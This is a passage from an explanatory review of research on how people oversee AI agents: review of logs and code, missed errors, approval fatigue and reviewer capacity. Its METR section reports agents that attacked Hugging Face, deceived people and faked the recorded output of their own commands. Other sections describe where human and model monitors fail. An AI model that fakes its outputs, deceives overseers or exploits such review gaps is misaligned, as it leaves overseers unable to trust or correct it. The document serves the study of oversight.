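- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer who relied on the plan said, "I don't care what it does in between." In the failed runs, 37 of the 95 origins of failure came while the agents were taking on the task or planning, and a reader of the plan might catch some of those. A plan written at the start would probably show few of the other 58. Of these, 34 came while an agent was carrying out a step, and the other 24 came mostly while it was interpreting results or checking its work.

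Skimming can work if the error is easy to spot. Before submitting code, one developer read the name and inputs of every function to check whether it was needed.

Some developers read everything. One, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another read every line of a feature the agent had written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and thought the lines "looked legit". The second developer was much less likely to recognise a mistake because they were new to the language.

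The interviews record what developers say they do, and people are often wrong about where their attention went. Dhanorkar and colleagues also caution that their participants mostly gave agents small tasks. A glance that is enough for a two-minute run would cover very little of an overnight one.

### When people can't read the log themselves

Some logs are so large that people can read only a tiny part of them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how reviewers handled such a case. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

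The investigators had about 1,300 action logs and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Many of the logs were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 66 hours to read at the pace estimated earlier.

They divided the reading between simple text searches, AI models and themselves:

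| Reader | Messages and files | Action logs |
|---|---|---|
| Text searches | Separated files from messages and sorted messages into types, such as questions and results | Selected the logs of agents that had used the message board |
| Models | Sorted messages by the project they belonged to | Went through all the logs twelve times |
| People | Read many of the messages | Read selected passages, mostly ones the models had found, and some random ones |

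On each pass through the logs, a model looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding log and wrote a report.

The investigators also tested whether they had the right logs. OpenAI had first given them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify the writer of only three of those. OpenAI later found six. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set of logs, a model traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. This shows that most of the relevant activity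 was in the logs, but it doesn't show whether anyone recognised what it meant.

Recognition was harder to check. One model left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. Both errors went unnoticed for some time. The models also missed things they hadn't been told to look for. A search for deception missed agents that had faked the recorded output of their own commands, while a later search for tampering led to at least 96 cases. Developers in the code-review experiment with planted security faults also tended to miss what they hadn't been told to look for.

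The investigators then had to review the models' reports, which came to well over a thousand pages, or about 35 hours of reading at 400 words a page. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. METR acknowledges that the investigators had to defer substantially to the models and probably missed some errors.

Reading the passages a model picks out can reveal its false alarms, but not the problems it missed. Randomly chosen passages can reveal those misses, although a few passages cover very little of 1,300 logs.

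## Why active checking still misses errors

Reviewers miss errors even in work short enough to read in full, and even when they run tests and ask the agent about its code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how 36 people checked functions written by a coding agent. The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The researchers planned these errors. Participants had a written list of requirements, an editor, a panel for running the code on their own inputs, and a set of automatic checks that the code had to pass before they could submit it. The instructions warned that these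 checks covered only basic functionality.

### A sensible test that can't find the error

One task, called Billing, asked for a function that works out each member's total. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. These tests, with invented amounts, show how easily a participant could miss the mistake:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
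|---|---|---|
| A $50 approved charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 approved charge and a $20 cancelled charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 approved charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second test is sensible because the requirements include cancellations, but the code can pass it without handling refunds. Only the third test reveals the defect. Participants could also find the defect by reading the code and noticing that it never subtracts refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily help.

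### Most of the loss came from choosing what to check

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got by combining participants' messages and tests with automatic records of their actions. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, so very few misses came from not checking at all.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of tasks from the previous stage | Defects lost before this stage |
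|---|---|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 | | |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% | 29 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% | 5 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% | 4 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without following this route, so the first loss is 29 and not 31. The paper's text says they did so by inspecting and editing the code, but a caption attributes one of the two to a generic check.)

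Of the 43 defects that participants failed to fix, 29 (67%) were in tasks where they never checked a relevant risk. In 23 of these, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example. In the other six, they relied on the required checks alone.

If everyone had checked a relevant risk and the later rates had stayed the same, participants would have fixed 65% of the defects. Perfecting any one of the later stages would have raised the total only to about 45%. The 65% is probably too high, because the people who thought of a relevant check may also have been better at interpreting the result. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

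The interviews include examples of both kinds of checking. One participant mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the function ignored capital letters, tested this, and found that the code failed.

The stages describe only what participants visibly did. Someone who silently read the refund code and wrongly decided it was fine would count as having made no relevant check, so some of the 29 losses may really be failures of recognition. The coding also required judgement, and two researchers agreed on 75% of a sample they both coded.

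### What improved in the second round

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first, although they were no more likely to go beyond the required checks (91% of tasks compared with 92%).

The largest changes came later in the process. Participants checked a relevant risk in 63% of tasks, up from 50%. Once they had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 tasks, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants got better at targeting their checks and interpreting the results. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant after adjusting for the task, but the increase in relevant checks was not.

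Every participant saw their results between rounds, so practice might explain some of the improvement. Some participants may also have learned to expect a trick. One said that failing a first-round task made them think there "might be a trap in the questions". Ordinary users seldom find out so quickly or clearly that they have approved faulty code.

### Confidence says little about whether the code is right

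After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to fix the silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager who asked for a second review only when the rating was below 4 would have let those 34 faulty solutions through. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

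Seeing their first-round results didn't noticeably improve the match between participants' confidence and their performance. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 for the defects they fixed and 3.94 for those they didn't.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar pattern with errors that language models had made themselves. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true, in this case about a function's result. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged assertions generated by two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so their judgements were better than guessing. Yet their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly.

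One function in the study returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but could keep duplicates from the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

Explanations could make people more confident without improving their judgement. Programmers reported more confidence when a model's comment left out part of what the assertion required than when there was no comment (4.25 versus 3.99). They judged 54% of assertions correctly with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, although the researchers treat that drop as anecdotal.

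Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative in the coding-agent study. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave these ratings after the task, and finding a bug may make people feel thorough. The ratings were also a poor way to compare people, since those who generally rated themselves highly didn't necessarily spend longer or run more tests.

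### Why more time may not produce more catches

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This difference doesn't show that slowing down would help, because the times cover the whole task. Participants who found the refund error also had to correct the code and test it again. Comparing tasks done by the same person doesn't remove this extra time.

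The differences between tasks also don't suggest that more time leads to more catches:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6.1 min | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10.1 min | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 6.4 min | 4.27 |
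| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7.9 min | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7.3 min | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 8.7 min | 4.08 |

Participants spent longer on Conflicts than on Billing but fixed far fewer defects. The faulty code in Conflicts used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at 10:00 appeared to overlap with one starting at 10:00. A participant could test several overlapping classes without trying a pair where one starts exactly when the other ends.

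The assertion study measures time more cleanly because participants only had to judge the code, not repair it. They averaged 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. For correct assertions, time barely differed between right and wrong answers (103 and 108 seconds). So catching an error seems to take longer even without repairs, but the gap is much smaller than in the coding-agent study.

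The extra 26 seconds may come after people notice a problem, so the difference doesn't show that making people spend longer would help them catch more errors. In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example that would break it, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Testing whether time itself helps would require randomly assigning people to different time limits.

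### Why gaze didn't identify careful checking

Participants in the coding-agent study wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze. Across all silent-defect tasks, they made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they didn't (167). They also made fewer and shorter saccades. People who catch defects may look around more calmly.

But the pattern didn't hold within individuals. Among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, saccade measures didn't differ reliably between the two tasks. The difference in fixation rate reversed, and they made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they fixed the defect.

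This reversal can happen when people who catch more defects also tend to fixate less often. Suppose one programmer makes 133 fixations a minute when missing a defect and 140 when catching one, while another makes 173 and 180. Both fixate more often when they catch a defect. But if the first programmer makes most of the catches, the average fixation rate can be lower for catches than for misses. An alarm based on that average would mostly reflect which programmer was reviewing and would be a poor indicator of whether they were checking carefully at that moment.

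After adjusting for time on task and other factors, the researchers couldn't tell whether a participant was more or less likely to fix a defect when their fixation rate was higher. Heart and breathing measures didn't reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones either. Time without typing looked more promising, at 62% of the task when participants fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't. Participants may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, but the recordings can't confirm this.

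The reported gaze measures cover whole tasks, not individual lines of code, so they don't show whether participants looked at the faulty line. They also can't distinguish people who never looked at the refund code from those who read it and thought it was fine.

### A visible failure may help briefly

Participants seemed more alert to silent defects just after the agent had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the visible failure was on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have restored their trust, which would fit with research on complacency.

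This evidence is only suggestive. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. The mix matters because participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. The difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average, but a small change in the data could make it insignificant. The two groups total 13 fixed defects in 35 tasks, or 37%, while the paper elsewhere gives 40% for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14. If the missing case belonged to the smaller group, a simple comparison of the task counts would no longer be significant.

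Seeing a visible failure also had no overall benefit. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before one in the same round and 40% of those that came after. The researchers arrived at the idea that a failure sharpens attention for one task, and that this effect then wears off, only after they divided the results by timing.

### Looking at a lesion without recognising it

Radiology studies can come closer to explaining why someone missed an abnormality, because researchers know where it is and can check whether the radiologist looked at it. The research on looking without recognising, overlooking unexpected objects and stopping after a first find mostly uses medical images or artificial search tasks, so it applies to AI output only by analogy. The results on confidence and choice of checks, however, come from people judging code from AI tools.

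*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites estimates that radiologists miss as many as 30% of cancers, and that more than a third of those misses happen because they never look directly at the area around the cancer. In many of the other cases, they may have looked close enough to the cancer to find it. This is broadly consistent with the lung research described earlier, in which readers had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

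For misses like these, software that only directed a radiologist's eyes to the right place wouldn't necessarily help. The closest equivalent in the coding-agent study is the five tasks in which participants had evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. They had already chosen the right thing to check, so telling them what to test, such as refunds, would not have fixed the problem.

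### Missing something in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. The best-known medical example is the gorilla experiment described earlier, from *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013). The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average lung nodule. More than half of the radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). All 25 people without medical training also missed it.

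Radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas in scans, so a more useful experiment tested whether they would miss abnormalities that mattered to the patient. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three (66%) didn't report the mass, and 15 (30%) didn't report the lymph nodes. More of them may have missed the mass because it was outside the chest wall, away from where they were looking for nodules.

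Being busy with a task can make this worse. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the scene. Of those asked to count the movements of two instruments, 3 of 39 (8%) noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 (47%) of those who watched without counting. Counting made almost no difference to whether they noticed a stray stitch in the centre. A checking task such as ticking off every permission an agent used might likewise leave a reviewer with less attention for errors elsewhere.

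Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from missing things they don't expect. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The studies were small, and the results are compatible with either a substantial benefit from expertise or a slight disadvantage.

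Many missed errors don't count as inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues argue that the term applies only when the missed object is entirely unexpected and people can do their main task without noticing it. Participants in the coding-agent study had to make sure their code met all the requirements, so missing the refund error doesn't qualify. A reviewer who checks only an agent's permissions and overlooks the failed deletion would be a better example.

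Researchers could test this with text by asking reviewers to check the sources in an AI-written memo that contains a plainly wrong instruction in one paragraph. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) used a similar design in *Don't blink*. They asked doctors to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*.

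### Stopping after the first find

Finding one error can also make people less likely to find another. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, because they originally thought that people stopped looking once they were satisfied with their first find. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* and *How did I miss that?* both describe this explanation as disproved, but a newer experiment suggests that the explanation is at least partly right.

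In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests and jungles. Some pictures contained an obvious face, some a faint one and some both. The researchers made the one-face pictures by removing a face from a two-face picture, so the faint face looked exactly the same with or without the obvious one. Participants clicked on every face they could find and decided when to stop.

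| Participants | Found the faint face when it was alone | Found it when there was also an obvious face |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members of the public | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

People stopped searching sooner after finding one target. When members of the public missed a faint face that was the only one in a picture, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up. When they found an obvious face but missed the faint one, they searched for only 12.8 seconds, not counting the time spent reporting the first face. Those who generally searched longer after finding an obvious face also found more of the faint ones. Radiologists stopped sooner too, although a programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting their reporting time.

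Older studies may have missed early stopping because they measured total time, which includes time spent examining the first find. Hollingworth and colleagues describe a study of chest scans in which adding an obvious nodule didn't significantly change total reading time. Readers spent about nine seconds longer on the part of the scan with the nodule but about twelve seconds less on the rest. A review tool that records only total time could hide the same shift.

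Early stopping is probably not the only cause. After finding one abnormality, people may start looking for others like it, or the first may take up attention they need to find the second. In the face experiment, participants had a target of 30 seconds per picture. This may have encouraged the radiologists to stop, since they used almost all of their time, but members of the public showed the same effect even though they finished with plenty of time left.

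A reviewer of an AI-written diff might similarly find one bug, send the change back and never reach the missing permission check. The coding-agent study couldn't test this because each faulty solution contained only one planted defect. The earlier experiment with review comments is closer, but it didn't establish whether a comment about one bug makes reviewers miss other types, and being shown a bug differs from finding one. To test this directly, researchers could plant a subtle bug in an AI-written change, add an obvious one for half the reviewers, and compare how many in each group find the subtle bug.

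## What rare errors, repeated approvals and fatigue do to checking

Most reviews find no errors because most of the output is fine. Someone approving an agent's work for the hundredth time this week is looking for something rare, may have been reviewing for hours, and has learned that the agent is usually right. Rare errors, long sessions and learned trust can each reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Psychologists have mostly studied these factors separately, but they tend to occur together in data on the review of AI work.

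### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate quadrupled when the share of simulated bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in later experiments, untrained people missed at least 40% of targets that appeared in 10% of displays or fewer. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

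A reviewer who misses rare errors isn't necessarily careless. Suppose reviewers roughly judge how suspicious each item is and flag everything above some threshold. In the invented example below, three reviewers each check 1,000 items, ten of which contain errors. They are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones (a sensitivity, or d′, of 2) and differ only in their thresholds.

| Threshold for flagging | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound items flagged, of 990 | Total mistakes |
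|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.4 | 157 | 159 |
| Medium | 5.8 | 36 | 40 |
| High | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The third reviewer makes the fewest mistakes in total but misses nine errors out of ten. When errors are rare, raising the threshold for flagging them makes sense if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, but it is a terrible choice if a miss means a deleted database.

The laboratory evidence fits this account well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where roughly half the trials had targets with searches where 1–30% did, most often 2–5%. At low prevalence, people's threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size is probably smaller,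 since small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly hear that "nothing here" was correct, which teaches them to keep saying it. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reversed, and people began to count borderline cases as members of the rare category.

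It's unclear whether reviewing AI work is more like the experimental condition with feedback or the one without. Nobody marks each approval right or wrong, so the effect might be mild. But when a reviewer approves a change and nothing visibly breaks, this feels like confirmation, even if the change contains a silent defect. Such misleading feedback could raise the threshold just as trial-by-trial feedback does. None of the experiments here tested this with AI output.

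### A higher threshold or an earlier stop?

Rarity may also make people give up sooner. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, note that people answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, searchers never inspected many of the targets they missed. A leading account therefore has two thresholds, one for how much evidence it takes to call something a target and one for how long to search before quitting.

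The result about sensitivity doesn't show how much early stopping and a higher threshold for evidence each contribute. Someone who quits early examines fewer items, so they find fewer targets and have fewer chances to mistake a harmless item for one. Hits and false alarms fall together, much as they would with a higher threshold. Eye tracking can better separate the two explanations, and the findings on uninspected targets suggest that early stopping does contribute to the effect.

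Both explanations are disputed. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, in moving displays, rarity changes the activation threshold, which is roughly how much an item must resemble the target before a person inspects it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare, which causes them to miss those targets.

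These accounts predict different failures in the 180-step log. A reviewer with a high threshold opens step 112, sees "0 rows affected", and decides it's probably nothing. A reviewer who stops early never reaches that step. A reviewer whose mind is wandering scrolls past it, missing a problem they would have recognised when more attentive. Lowering the threshold helps only the first reviewer, and forcing reviewers to open every step helps mainly the second.

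The obvious ways to help people find rare targets in visual search have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. A related idea is to add known test cases to the ordinary workload. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

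### Long sessions

Vigilance decline is a drop in detection over time, which can happen even if targets stay equally common. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s with a clock whose pointer moved in equal steps but occasionally jumped two steps at once. People watched for up to two hours, reporting the double jumps, and missed more of them after the first half-hour.

A double jump is over in an instant, however, so a brief lapse in attention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays up until the reader moves on. A finished answer or action log also stays up, so a tired reviewer can reread a paragraph, but only if they realise they weren't paying attention the first time. The clock is a much closer match for watching an agent work live, where a wrong click may be on the screen for a second.

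There is little direct evidence on how time on task affects people reviewing AI work. Participants in the coding-agent study improved between rounds, but they saw their results in between, and six tasks is less than a day's work. To isolate the effect of time on task, researchers would have to keep the share of errors constant, place the errors at random points, and withhold results until the end.

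### Trust in a system that is usually right

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability justifies. Automation bias means relying on the system's output instead of searching for information oneself, and so missing problems the system didn't report or following its bad advice. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both. People with several tasks take attention away from the system that seems to need it least. They may also look straight at contradictory information without taking it in.

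This differs from the prevalence effect, in which a baggage screener learns that weapons are rare, because the reviewer learns to trust a particular agent. If reviewers check less because they trust the agent, replacing it with an unfamiliar one that makes errors equally often should restore some checking. If they check less because errors are rare, the swap should make little difference, and if they are tired, a rest should help more. One visible failure may also restore checking, as the coding-agent study weakly suggested, though probably not for long.

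*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes automation bias from decision fatigue, in which repeated approval requests reduce scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but in usage data both appear as a click on "approve".

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

For most of its history, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People approved 93% of prompts, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

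Neither number shows that people weren't reading. If almost every command is harmless, a perfect reviewer approves almost everything. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Reads nothing and rejects at random | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

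The approval rate is the same in both cases, but the catch rate is 100% in one and zero in the other. The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could come from less careful users, a better agent or a different way of counting.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they don't approve everything by reflex. But this figure doesn't measure how carefully they read commands. People reject a plan because they would rather do it another way, and few programmers have strong preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder.

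Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

That catch rate is well below what people manage in most laboratory searches for rare targets. The testers had not been asked to look for danger, which probably matters a great deal, as it did in the code-review experiment with planted security faults. They also had no project of their own to lose, but people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful than people who don't. Anthropic published the study to announce a product that replaces most of these prompts, and the study reports no false alarm rate for the testers.

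Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has also learned that dangerous ones are rare and that the agent behaves well. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

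The product, auto mode, uses a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and risky), which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it let through. A person reviewing only those 116 would therefore have added very little in this experiment, although someone who sees only a few prompts might read them far more carefully than these testers did.

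### What users do as they gain experience

Many users no longer approve every command. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw.

An earlier Anthropic analysis from February 2026 compared new and experienced users. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each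 step to stepping in when something looks unusual.

That may be a sensible way to use attention. The product also makes it partly inevitable, because someone who has turned off the prompts can only object while the agent is working by interrupting it. Anthropic cautions, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may only reflect users configuring the tool to their taste. People who reach 750 sessions also liked Claude Code enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the beginning. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

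### The work of verifying

Checking AI output is tiring regardless of how many errors it contains. Fan, Liu and colleagues had 60 people solve three Python tasks with and without an AI assistant. The assistant came in three forms (inline suggestions, a chat window and a structured prompt), all running the same model so that only the interface differed. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper of the same name, the assistant lowered workload, sped people up and improved correctness.

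The team also built a measure of "verification load" from people's recorded behaviour. It combines failures, the time before the code first compiled, how much people rewrote, how often they paused and how often they switched between activities. Stress and fatigue increased over the tasks, and verification load statistically accounted for part of that increase.

The index is a reasonable start, but tired programmers also produce pauses, rewrites and failures, so some of the association could come from fatigue raising the index. A high score also doesn't mean that someone checked carefully, since a person who accepts bad code and then spends ten minutes repairing it would score highly. The experiment links checking work to feeling tired, but doesn't show whether tired people let more errors through.

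*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about workload. It found that AI assistance increased the workload of people trying to understand existing code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they still have to understand the code, and now also have to compare the assistant's account with their own.

Both results can be right. An assistant that writes code saves the programmer the time of writing it, which may exceed the time spent checking it. Someone who only has to understand code saves less, because checking an explanation requires much of the understanding it was supposed to provide. Reviewing an AI-written diff is closer to the second situation, so an AI-written summary of the diff would save less time than it appears to, at least for a reviewer who checks the summary.

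Interviews and surveys give the same impression. A software practitioner in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they had to go through results line by line because they were accountable for them, and that AI had not eased their cognitive load. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants reported mental strain from processing AI output and repeatedly checking it. Both studies recorded how people felt and did not measure what they missed.

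### When the output doubles

Tiredness aside, there may just be too much to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint in its simplest form:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewing time available. If V doubles while L and C stay the same, a team that was exactly at capacity can properly review only half of its outputs, or must give each one half the time.

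He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a similar case at a software company, analysing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the company's total volume grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

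| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares alone don't show how much reviewing people still did. If the "before" figures cover the same period as the baseline for volume, then for every 100 pull requests before there were 310 after. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, the number approved without comment from 50 to about 145, and the number that no person reviewed from 11 to about 100. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so each wrote only slightly more reviews than before. He and colleagues likewise find that the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have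 had a roughly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person.

A silent approval is as ambiguous as an approved permission prompt. The reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say, but it would be odd if the share of such changes stayed the same while everyone's workload doubled.

Reviewers don't appear to have checked code less carefully because an AI wrote it. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The decline in review looks more like a result of too little time than of complacency, although some of it came from the company's decision late in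 the study to approve some changes automatically.

After review became thinner, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes didn't become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. This is some evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But people can only undo a faulty change once they notice the problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had no limit on its AI spending.

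The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations working on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI got a formal human review, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate was lowest, below 30%, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI use, so AI can't be the whole reason. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

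### Attention as a budget

If attention is limited, asking people to review more could reduce the number of problems they catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. A guard program gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Turan labelled 125 coding actions for the test, of which 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. Many were deliberately hard to classify.

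With a reviewer who never tires, the best policy on these actions was to send the person almost everything, because the guard couldn't reliably recognise the safe ones and Turan set the cost of a missed danger far above that of an unnecessary request. The simulation then lets the reviewer tire. The chance that they correctly judge the request at position ℓ in the queue is:

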